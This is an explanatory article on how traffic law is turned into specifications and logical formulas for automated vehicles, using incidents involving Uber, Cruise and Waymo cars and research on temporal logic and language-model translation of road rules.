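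Conversely, legal driving can strike people as bad driving. Rule 113 of the British *Highway Code* allows drivers to switch their headlights off at night on roads with street lighting, but Collenette and colleagues observe that a car doing this would worry other road users. The Code uses "must" for rules with legal force and "should" for advice, although a court may take a driver's failure to follow the advice into account. Collenette and colleagues analysed all 307 rules, then wrote a program that takes a description of the situation and returns a list of actions, each marked "must" or "should".

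To see how the distinction affects driving, Collenette and colleagues tested two cars in a simple simulation. One followed all the advice. The other, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" rules and otherwise tried to finish as fast as possible. Both stopped at red lights, but the morally bankrupt car stayed in the overtaking lane after overtaking and cut in front of oncoming traffic when it turned right. They would have failed it in a driving test. The legal duties in the Code include being considerate to other road users, and their program returns this as an action, in the same list as turning off the fog lights. But they did not define what a considerate car does, so the instruction had no effect.

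An oracle that enforces only the "must" rules passes the car that cuts in front of traffic. If it also enforces every "should", it fails cars that departed from the advice for a good reason.

Police often don't see small violations by human drivers, and can overlook those they do see. Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021), in *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road*, note that both applying and enforcing traffic law depend on this discretion. An automated vehicle records its own speed and position, so in principle the authorities could find every violation. If they prosecuted all of them, the cars would have to follow the law more strictly than the human drivers around them. If they did not, someone would have to write a new rule stating how much speeding to ignore.

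### May a car break a rule for safety?

In 2020, experts advising the European Commission on the ethics of automated vehicles described traffic rules as a means to road safety. They concluded that safety sometimes requires a car to break a rule, and offered three options for these situations. Lawmakers can change the rule, the car can hand the decision to a human, or the car can break the rule, provided that it can explain why and the courts can judge the explanation afterwards. The experts ruled out comfort and efficiency as reasons for breaking a rule. On that view, Prakken's driver who passes the stationary vehicle would need a change in the law, since waiting behind it is safe.

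The law excuses some of these cases. Under Dutch law, a driver may run a red light when this is safe and necessary to get a wounded person to hospital quickly, because a general principle protects people who break a rule for a legitimate interest.

In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) develop the experts' recommendation, using speeding and mounting the pavement as their cases. Three of these five authors also helped write the 2020 report, so their support for it is not independent. They argue that programmers cannot foresee every situation and that extra rules just for automated vehicles would have the same defect. They want governments to define "ethical goal functions", which a car would use to compare the likely outcomes of its options, including the illegal ones. This would cover situations that no rule mentions. But governments would then face another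 specification problem, because they would have to decide, for instance, how much extra risk to a pedestrian on the pavement is acceptable in order to let an ambulance through.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that breaking rules has a drawback, because other road users rely on them to predict what a car will do. They cite a study in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be hit from behind. Its author suspected that the way automated vehicles stop at junctions contributed. If drivers already misjudge cars that mostly follow the rules, they may find it even harder to predict cars that sometimes break them.

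When the Law Commissions asked the British public whether automated vehicles should ever exceed the speed limit, mount the pavement or edge through a group of pedestrians, the responses were very mixed. Ricci and colleagues object to this framing, arguing that developers and regulators concentrate on rare exceptions as if the ordinary rules were already clear. People in their focus groups in and around Bristol wanted to know how the cars would handle everyday situations, such as overtaking a cyclist or pulling out of a busy junction.

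Any exception that lets a car break traffic rules makes the simplest test oracles less reliable. A program can detect that a car crossed a red light, but if crossing is sometimes correct, the program must also determine whether the car had a good enough reason and whether stopping would have been more dangerous.

### Three ways to make a car follow the law

Prakken compares three ways to design a law-abiding car. In one, "regimentation", engineers build the car so that it cannot behave unlawfully, and check this in advance against a model of the law. The car does no legal reasoning. This is the usual approach for ordinary machines, and it gives the strongest guarantee. It works less well in more varied surroundings, because engineers can check only the situations they can predict. Some developers test against "play books" of scenarios instead. Prakken cites two other researchers' warning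 that the understanding of the law behind such scenarios may be incomplete or too simple, and that this is hard to notice when nobody has written that understanding down.

A car could also reason about the law while it drives. Logic can handle the structure and priority of the rules, but Prakken finds that it cannot interpret open-textured terms or recognise new exceptions. Lawyers would turn to earlier court decisions, and researchers have built programs that argue from precedents, but Prakken doubts that such programs would help a car. Some of the most influential were designed for disputes between opposing parties, and a car deciding how to drive has no opponent. The Dutch decisions on traffic liability are also too few and too inconsistent to yield reliable instructions for driving.

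The remaining option is to train the car on many examples until it behaves lawfully. Prakken thinks that training a robot to cope with all of daily life might amount to solving the hard problem of giving a machine common sense. Training might be more realistic for more modest systems, but he leaves open whether driverless cars are among them. It also can't guarantee lawful behaviour, so developers still need an explicit statement of what the law requires, as with the other two approaches. He recommends that government, industry and perhaps insurers agree on standards that turn the law's vague terms into requirements developers can implement. Court decisions would also be more useful for testing the car than inside it, because a tester could turn the facts of a case into a test scenario.

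### Highway codes as programs

Researchers have continued to turn traffic codes into programs. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) encodes the *Highway Code*'s rules on junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into the programming language Prolog. People and cars could then use the same text. The paper reports that the "must" rules were fairly easy to encode, but that phrases like "take extra care" sometimes needed more rules to supply the common sense that human readers already have.

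The follow-up is Sartor and Wyner's *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in December 2025. Its examples show how easily encoding can change a rule. Rule 170 advises drivers to give way to pedestrians crossing or waiting to cross a road that the driver is turning into or out of. The encoded rule applies whenever the vehicle is at a junction and a pedestrian is crossing or waiting, with no condition about turning. It would therefore advise a car driving straight on along the main road to give way to someone waiting at the kerb of a side street. Rule 171 requires drivers to stop at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. The printed encoding covers the stop but omits the gap, which is harder to define.

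Sartor and Wyner also try to deal with exceptions that nobody has listed. In their framework, the stop sign rule does not apply to emergency vehicles or to any vehicle that has a "justification", such as taking a patient to hospital. The rule as printed does not check whether the justification is a good one. A separate program, the "validator", does that after the event and decides whether to impose a penalty, as a police officer or judge would. The validator is in effect a test oracle, and it still needs a way to tell good justifications from bad ones. They suggest that it might one day compare the case with earlier ones. This may suit a validator better than a moving car, because the validator has time to weigh both sides.

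Some rules make little sense for a machine. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, give the example of Rule 161, which tells drivers to use all their mirrors, although a car with sensors on every side may not need any. Another rule makes the driver responsible for fastening children's seat belts. If there is no driver, lawmakers have to decide whether that duty passes to the car or to an adult passenger. McLachlan and colleagues trace such problems to the traditional split between precise technical rules for manufacturers, such as how to build brakes, and vague rules for drivers, such as when to use them. A company that makes a driverless car has to satisfy both kinds of rule.

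At least part of this work has to be repeated for each country. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a system to follow the traffic rules of the country where it operates. Collenette and colleagues keep their rules in a separate module so that a car can load a different set at a border. This is enough for simple differences. Cars have to stop at a red light almost everywhere, but many countries make an exception for a green arrow that lets drivers turn right, or left in Britain, as *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) points out.

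Other differences are harder to put in a module. The strict Dutch approach to accidents with cyclists comes largely from court decisions, and what a driver should expect can vary even within the country. One Dutch court remarked that it is not unusual for people in a large city like Amsterdam to cycle in the dark without lights. A careful driver there looks out for unlit cyclists, even though the traffic rules require lights.

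## What has happened on the road where a situation was not provided for?

An automated vehicle may do something wrong on the road because its developers had no rule for the situation, or had a rule that prescribed the wrong action. Both are faults in the behavioural specification. The car may also fail to carry out a correct rule, for example because its software did not recognise what was in front of it, and this can happen even if the specification is perfect. If nobody can list all driving situations in advance, many failures on real roads should come from missing rules.

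Five well-documented cases allow a rough check. Some accounts come from US accident investigators. Others come from recall reports, in which the manufacturer describes a defect to the regulator, so the explanation of what went wrong is often the company's own.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with street lighting but no crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

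The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing 44 mph and was still more than 100 metres away. At the strongest braking the software allowed, 7 m/s², it needed roughly 30 metres to stop once the brakes were fully applied.

But the software could not determine where she was going. It classified her first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and then classified her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been. It then treated her as stationary, or predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

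By then the car needed to brake harder than its limits allowed, which the software treated as an emergency. It therefore delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still avoid the collision altogether. It could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

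At the start of that second, the car was about 22 metres from her and would have needed about 27 metres to stop, braking at 7 m/s². If it had braked that hard and the brakes had taken hold at once, it would still have hit her at about 17 mph.

A driver can slow down for a shape on the road without knowing whether it is a cyclist or someone on foot. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had been looking down towards a phone, and the NTSB gave this distraction as the probable cause.

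The Tempe crash is also the clearest example of a missing rule. According to the NTSB, the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it had steadily classified them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one. The system did have braking rules, but they were wrong. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the classification changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent the collision.

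People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so Uber's developers could easily have foreseen this situation. The case shows that a specification had a serious gap, but it is weak evidence that such gaps are unavoidable.

### Pulling over with someone under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi's software then classified the accident as a side impact, and that the taxi pulled over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

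Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, since a car stopped in traffic is a hazard to others, but a driver who had just run over a person would be expected to stay where they were and get out to look. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why its car had moved. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found three errors that led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged the car's own position.

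This was mainly a failure to carry out a known rule. The car had a suitable response available, but the software selected another because it had misidentified the type of accident. The rules arguably had a gap as well. A car may be unable to identify what it has just hit, and its developers have to decide what it should do then. If the rule had been to stay still until someone had checked underneath, the car would not have dragged the woman, however the software had classified the impact.

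Cruise recalled the software, which was running on 950 vehicles. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quotes Cruise as saying that the car might pull over instead of staying put "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". This description does not specify when a pullover is desired, although Cruise gave a pedestrian lying low in the car's path as one case in which the fault could occur. According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, in part because it had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

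### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. This is one of the easier traffic rules to apply, because the red lights are either flashing or not. But from September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past while children might still have been getting on or off.

Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software also had features to keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a new software version that changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With this version, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking that bus, or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

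Both rules are sensible, but the software gave the wrong one priority. The features for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour until Waymo changed a different part of the software. The company's fix gives precedence to staying stopped for a school bus.

It is easy to write an oracle for this fault that fails any car that passes a school bus with its stop arm out. In simulation, however, the oracle would have caught the fault only if the test included a bus that the software wrongly calculated the car was blocking. Waymo identified the first known case, on 22 September, by monitoring its cars on the road. Its engineers found the cause in October, after such events became more frequent.

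By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The Austin school district counted 19 incidents and asked the company to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off, according to a letter from NHTSA.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the update. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus coming the other way and sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The error this time was the assistant's, since the software had the right rule and sent the right question. Five human drivers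 also passed the bus during that stop.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 update had fixed the defect. Most of the school bus incidents took place after Waymo had reported finishing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said he is confident that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026).

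### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have driven into freeway construction zones during two separate periods in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases from the spring. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs six times without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an area where people were working.

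Any driver would be expected to stay out of a construction zone. Waymo gave two explanations for why its cars entered, but did not say which applied to each car in May. One was that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, which would be a failure to carry out a known rule. The other was that it had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, which would be a wrong ranking of rules, as with the school buses.

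Waymo took its cars off freeways and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it detects that the car may be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The changes did not prevent eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, or another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

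In another incident that month, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came upon a "traffic break", in which patrol cars hold back traffic so that a crew can clear debris. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and officers closed the gap. Potter dates this to 6 November, but Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, dates it to 10 November. Going around stationary vehicles is often right, but even a person who had never seen a traffic break would understand that these vehicles were there to stop everyone.

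On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Within a week Waymo had paused freeway rides nationwide. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

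Waymo then filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November the company was still working on a permanent remedy. The other concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and Waymo completed the update for it on 6 November. That recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A person who has been told to stop will stay stopped when a lorry hides the officer for a moment. "Obey the officer's signals" doesn't specify how long a signal remains in force, so this looks like a missing rule, although Waymo's short description doesn't rule out other causes.

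### Flooded roads

Waymo also recalled its software in May 2026 because, on faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross could slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A careful driver would stop or turn back. As Waymo described the defect, the car had already detected the water, so the fault is more likely a wrong rule for responding to water than a failure to detect it.

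NHTSA noted that Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim measure. This shrank the operational design domain, as the freeway pause did later, so the specification had fewer situations to cover. But a company can only withdraw from a situation after noticing that its cars handle it badly.

### How many of these were gaps?

The Tempe crash supports the view that specifications are incomplete. The case of the hidden police officer probably does too, and the traffic break may. The Cruise accident and many of the construction-zone entries are weaker evidence, because the main problem was that the software misread the scene. The flood recall suggests that the software responded wrongly to a hazard the developers knew about.

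The school bus cases show that two reasonable rules can produce bad driving together if nobody has ranked them correctly for the situation. Checking each rule separately would not have revealed the problem. Texas had already written the school bus rule, and Waymo had programmed its cars to follow it, so these cases do not show that driving is too varied to write down.

Recognising a construction zone is arguably itself a matter of specification, because somebody has to define what counts as a closed lane when the cones are far apart or one has fallen over, and words like "lane" are hard to define for a computer. But if every recognition error counted as a gap in the specification, almost any failure would support the claim that a full specification is infeasible, and road incidents could no longer be used to test that claim.

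These five cases are also a skewed sample. School districts and police report a car when it breaks a well-known rule. If a car behaves oddly in a situation that no rule covers, there may be no violation to report unless someone gets hurt. Public records therefore probably underrepresent cases where a rule was missing, relative to cases where one was broken.

### Why a low crash rate does not settle the matter

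Waymo's cars have a good crash record despite these failures. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in November 2026. Serious accidents still happen, and NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating one from January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

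Self-driving cars can have a low crash rate even when their specification is incomplete, partly because most of the failures described here did not end in a crash. The school bus incidents behind the 2025 recall and the closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026 involved no collisions, so they are not included in counts of injury crashes. A car that lacks the right rule for a situation usually still has general ones, such as not hitting people. Waymo said in its school bus recall that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working while its cars drove past the buses. The California DMV still judged driving through active construction zones dangerous enough to ban, even though no car had hit a worker.

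Unusual situations also make up a small part of all driving. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the distance Waymo's cars covered, and Waymo's cars had 180, a reduction of 82%. If ten of those 180 happened because the specification had no rule for the situation, filling every gap would leave 170 and raise the reduction to 83%. The overall figure mostly reflects how well the cars handle ordinary traffic, where human drivers can be tired, drunk or distracted.

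The past rate may also be a poor guide when conditions change. Waymo's school bus problem appeared with a single software release, and the 82% figure covers many earlier versions as well. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake at the same time, whereas a human driver who misreads a row of cones usually affects one car. Seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes on 18 May alone.

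## How are traffic rules turned into logical formulas, and what gets lost?

A computer can check recorded drives against the Texas school bus rule only if someone has written the rule as a precise condition. Researchers usually write such conditions in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true always, eventually or within a set time.

### How temporal logic works

The basic parts of a formula are predicates, statements that are true or false at each moment of a recorded drive, such as "the bus's stop arm is out" or "the car is stationary". Engineers combine predicates using "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", and add temporal operators to specify when a statement must hold. "Always" means at every moment until the recording ends, and "eventually" means at least once.

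A formula can easily fail to capture what a rule is meant to require. "Always, if the school bus's stop arm is out, the car is stationary" fails every car that was moving when the arm came out, because no car can stop instantly. Adding a time bound fixes this, as in "always, if the stop arm comes out, the car is stationary at some moment in the next five seconds". But a car satisfies this version if it stops after four seconds and then drives past the bus while the arm is still out, which is roughly what Waymo's cars did in Texas. The engineer also needs the operator "until", to require that the car be stationary within five seconds and stay stationary until the arm goes back in.

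Linear temporal logic has all three operators but cannot express a duration such as five seconds. Metric temporal logic adds time bounds. Signal temporal logic has time bounds too, and its predicates compare a measured quantity with a number, as in "the gap is at least 20 metres". These comparisons let a program compute a robustness value, which measures by how much a drive satisfies or violates a formula.

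*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to compute a formula's value for a drive. In the simplest version, the value of "the gap is at least 20 metres" is the gap in metres minus 20. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the values they cover, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. The drive satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

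Suppose another car cuts in, and the rule requires the gap to reach 20 metres within three seconds.

| Seconds after the cut-in | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in metres | 12 | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| Gap minus 20 | −8 | −5 | −1 | 3 |

The value of "eventually, within three seconds" is the largest of the four values, which is 3, so the car satisfies the rule with 3 metres to spare. If the rule allowed only two seconds, the value would be −1, and the car would miss the target by a metre.

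This number is more informative than a pass or a fail, but it can mislead. "Always" keeps only the worst moment, so a car that is a metre too close for an instant gets the same value as one that is a metre too close for ten minutes. "And" keeps only the lowest value, even when the values are in different units. If a car is 2 metres too close and 5 km/h over the limit, the values are −2 and −5, so the result is −5, from the speeding. In metres per second the speeding is only −1.4, so the result is −2, from the gap. Researchers have proposed many alternative measures, including one by Halder and colleagues that combines violations in space and in time.

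### From a legal sentence to a formula

German traffic law forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason when others are following them. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) turned this rule and eight others for German motorways into formulas of metric temporal logic.

They began by collecting the legal sources, which included the German regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a treaty on which many national codes build) and court decisions. Then they restated each rule in plain language, so that lawyers could check it. In their restatement of the braking rule, a car must not brake abruptly without reason, and its braking is acceptable in three cases:

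- No vehicle is ahead, and the car brakes no harder than a set limit.
- There is an obstacle ahead, and the difference in acceleration stays within a set limit.
- The car is closer to the vehicle ahead in its lane than the safe distance.

All other braking counts as unnecessary. The next step was to define a predicate, "unnecessary braking", that covers everything outside the three cases. The last was to assemble the formula, in which G stands for "always" and ¬ for "not":

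G(¬ unnecessary_braking(ego vehicle, other vehicles))

The only logic here is "always" and "not". All the legal content is in the predicate, which replaces the words "compelling reason" with two limits and a distance.

Suppose a tester sets the braking limit for an empty road at 2 m/s². A car is alone on the motorway at 110 km/h when a deer runs out of the woods towards its lane, and the car brakes at 6 m/s². The empty-road limit applies because there are no other vehicles, so the drive violates the formula. Most people would call the deer a compelling reason to brake, but the predicate takes only vehicles as input, so the deer cannot affect the result.

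The formula can also miss faults. Suppose another car cuts in 15 metres ahead, going slightly faster than the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can, forcing the driver behind to swerve. The drive still satisfies the formula, because the gap was shorter than the safe distance and so the third case applies. A good driver would have let the gap grow by itself, but Sber's software at first failed to do this.

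An engineer could add a case for large animals, but would then need others for a ladder on the road, a police officer's signal and a burst tyre. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a later version of the rule without such a list. This version requires a justification whenever the car brakes abruptly, and the justification is that the car is carrying out a fail-safe action, a backup manoeuvre that brings it to a safe state. The formula accepts braking for the deer if the software responded with such a manoeuvre, but it would also accept an emergency stop for an obstacle that existed only in faulty sensor data. That is tolerable in SANDRA, where a language model proposes manoeuvres and the formula helps to screen them before the car acts. It is a problem for testers, because they need an independent verdict and this one depends on how the car's own software responded.

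### Rule sets written by hand

Turning a whole traffic code into logical formulas takes a lot of work, so researchers often start with one kind of road, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025).

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) formalised rules for overtaking and safe distance. They first wrote the rules with abstract predicates such as "safe distance", then expressed each predicate in terms of positions, speeds and accelerations. They verified that second step with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Isabelle can also generate the code that monitors a drive.

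Proofs of this kind rule out many programming errors, but they can't show whether a definition matches the law. Rizaldi and colleagues defined overtaking as changing lanes, passing a vehicle and returning to the original lane. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) reports that German courts count passing alone as overtaking. A car that passes another and stays in the left lane has therefore overtaken under German law, but not under the earlier definition.

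Esterle and colleagues wrote formulas for six German rules on dual carriageways. To make the formulas usable, they had to replace much of the rules' wording with conditions a computer can measure.

| German rule | What the formula checks |
|---|---|
| Overtake only at a "substantially higher speed" | The car is at least 10 km/h faster |
| Traffic on the right may go faster than traffic on the left when traffic is dense | At least eight vehicles are within 20 metres |
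| Do not speed up while another vehicle is overtaking | With a vehicle within 3 metres on the left, the car accelerates at no more than 0.5 m/s² |
| After overtaking, move back to the right as soon as possible | At each lane change, the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle behind |

The figure of 10 km/h comes from a court ruling about lorries, which Esterle and colleagues applied to cars for lack of a better one. Their threshold for dense traffic works out to about one car every nine metres in each lane of a two-lane carriageway, so the exception applies only when traffic is crawling. A car that passes another on the right in heavy traffic moving at 60 km/h therefore fails. The formula about being overtaken also applies in jams, so when two cars side by side move off together, the one on the right fails if it accelerates normally.

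The last row of the table shows the largest change. The law requires drivers to return to the right promptly, but the formula only forbids returning too early. A car that stays in the left lane for an hour satisfies the formula. Esterle and colleagues relaxed the rule because the duty to keep right has several exceptions. They left the rules on choosing a lane for later work.

The nine motorway rules by Maierhofer and colleagues cover more kinds of behaviour, including stopping, reversing and leaving a free path for emergency vehicles in a jam. Some of them make fuller use of temporal logic than the braking rule does. For example, the safe-distance rule has an exception for when another vehicle has just cut in front of the car. The formula checks whether a cut-in began within the last few seconds, which gives the driver those few seconds to restore the gap.

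*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a later paper by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covers junctions. It gives each approach to a junction a number based on its traffic sign and the car's direction. A car going straight ahead gets 5 if it has the sign for priority at the next junction, 3 if it has no sign, 2 at a give-way sign and 1 at a stop sign, and the car with the higher number has right of way. The formulas assume a clear view of the junction and leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, so testers could not have used them to judge the Waymo car that lost sight of the officer directing it.

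These omissions matter because many accidents happen at junctions. The paper cites German figures for 2019, in which manoeuvres such as turning and reversing caused 18.9% of car accidents and priority mistakes caused another 17.6%. Following too closely caused 16.1% and inappropriate speed 10.8%, but the rules against these are among the easier to formalise.

### When human drivers break the formulas

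Researchers often test their formulas on recordings of human traffic. Esterle and colleagues used recordings of cars merging in Germany and China. About 1% of the vehicles in the German recording, and more than 2% in the Chinese one, broke the formula for zipper merging, in which cars from two lanes take turns where one ends. In both countries, about one lane change in four left less than the safe distance to the vehicle behind. The German drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time, and the Chinese drivers about 4%.

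These rates depend on the formula as much as on the drivers. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations of the safe distance than an earlier study by Rizaldi and others, and they attribute the difference to their formula allowing the driver one second to react. At 50 km/h, this adds 14 metres to the required gap. Location also matters, since merging drivers have to accept small gaps. The formulas also encode German law, which the Chinese drivers had no reason to follow.

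A violation can therefore mean that the driver broke the law, that the formula is stricter than the law, or that a predicate contains an error. Esterle and colleagues treated a violation rate close to 100% as a likely sign of an error in the formula, and used the recordings to find and correct faulty predicates. This method works for large errors, but it can't show whether a rate of 25% is too high, because a quarter of drivers may really merge too closely. If engineers keep adjusting the numbers until most drivers pass, the formula will describe ordinary driving rather than the law.

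An automated vehicle that merged exactly as these people did would break the rule in one lane change in four. A stricter vehicle might wait a long time for a gap. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that strict compliance need not disturb traffic, because automated vehicles react faster than people. With the 0.4-second reaction time assumed in SANDRA, for example, the required gap at 50 km/h would be about 8 metres shorter than with a reaction time of one second. But this shortens only the gap in front, because the driver behind an automated vehicle that changes lanes is usually still a person.

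Violations also make recorded driving less useful for comparison. When Lin and colleagues tested SANDRA on 800 recorded urban scenes, they left the formalised traffic rules out of the check because earlier work had shown that many human drivers broke them.

### Translation by language models

Writing formulas by hand takes people who know both law and logic, so researchers have tried to have language models do it. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) made an early attempt in *TR2MTL*. They collected 50 traffic rules, mostly from German law and the Vienna Convention, and wrote a formula for each. Then they gave GPT-4 two worked examples that included the reasoning and asked it to translate the rest. It got about 73% right, compared with 44% when the examples did not include reasoning.

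The most common mistake was using the wrong logical connective. One rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", which means at either one. A formula with "and" would apply only to a car at both at once, so no car could break it. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 used "or", but the three smaller models in the test did not.

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) have the model work in four stages. It identifies who must do what and under which conditions, describes the traffic scene that the rule assumes, then writes the rule in Prolog, and finally sets out the result with an explanation. They tested the method on 20 rules that German courts have drawn from the ban on crossing a solid white line. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated 15 of them correctly with this method, 12 when it translated the ordinary wording directly, given 19 examples, and 11 when the input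 was in a looser version of Logical English.

The staged method did only slightly better than direct translation. It got four rules right that direct translation got wrong, and the reverse happened once, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the methods could handle a rule that forbids a driver even to begin overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do it without crossing the line, because they failed to connect the narrow lane with the ban. Prolog also has no built-in temporal operators, so the model tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban.

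Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, worked with much longer texts, 108 sections of Virginia's driving code that average 273 words each. In their system, NeuroSTAR, two language models write four formulas for each section. A program converts each formula into an automaton, a diagram of all the sequences of events that the formula accepts, and uses the automata to find sequences that some formulas accept and others reject. For instance, one formula might accept a car that stops and then moves off too early, while the others reject it. A language model reads the law and decides whether it allows that sequence, and the two models that wrote the formulas revise them accordingly. The process repeats until the formulas agree closely enough.

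The system needs these rounds because the models often translate the law differently. Their four first drafts had the same meaning for 87% of a set of short robot instructions, but for only 25% of the sections of the Virginia code. After revision, the drafts converged on one formula for 107 of the 108 sections, but one of those formulas was true of every possible drive, so it could never catch a fault.

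Most of NeuroSTAR's remaining errors came from missing vocabulary. The system could use only a fixed list of 352 predicates, which another language model had drawn up from the code. Virginia's section on aggressive driving describes several specific acts, such as speeding and following too closely, but NeuroSTAR reduced the section to "always, the car is not driving aggressively". It often dropped distances, speeds and the names of particular roads in the same way. Esterle and colleagues had done the opposite by replacing vague words with numbers.

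### Checking a translated formula

Manas and colleagues intended TR2MTL to assist a person who would check and edit its formulas. But people can find such formulas hard to read. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret signal temporal logic, but note that in practice experts write the formulas or engineers derive them from data.

Experts make mistakes too. Saha and colleagues examined four public datasets of sentences paired with formulas and removed 18 pairs in which the formula was wrong, was trivially true or false, or changed meaning when applied to a recording of finite length.

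Two of the example pairs printed in *TR2MTL* also look wrong. One defines a car as crossing a stop line if the line is in front of it now but not at the next moment. The formula reverses this, requiring that whenever the car crosses, the line moves from in front to behind. It therefore accepts a recording in which the line moves behind the car but the software never registers a crossing. A check for running red lights that relied on this formula could miss the offence.

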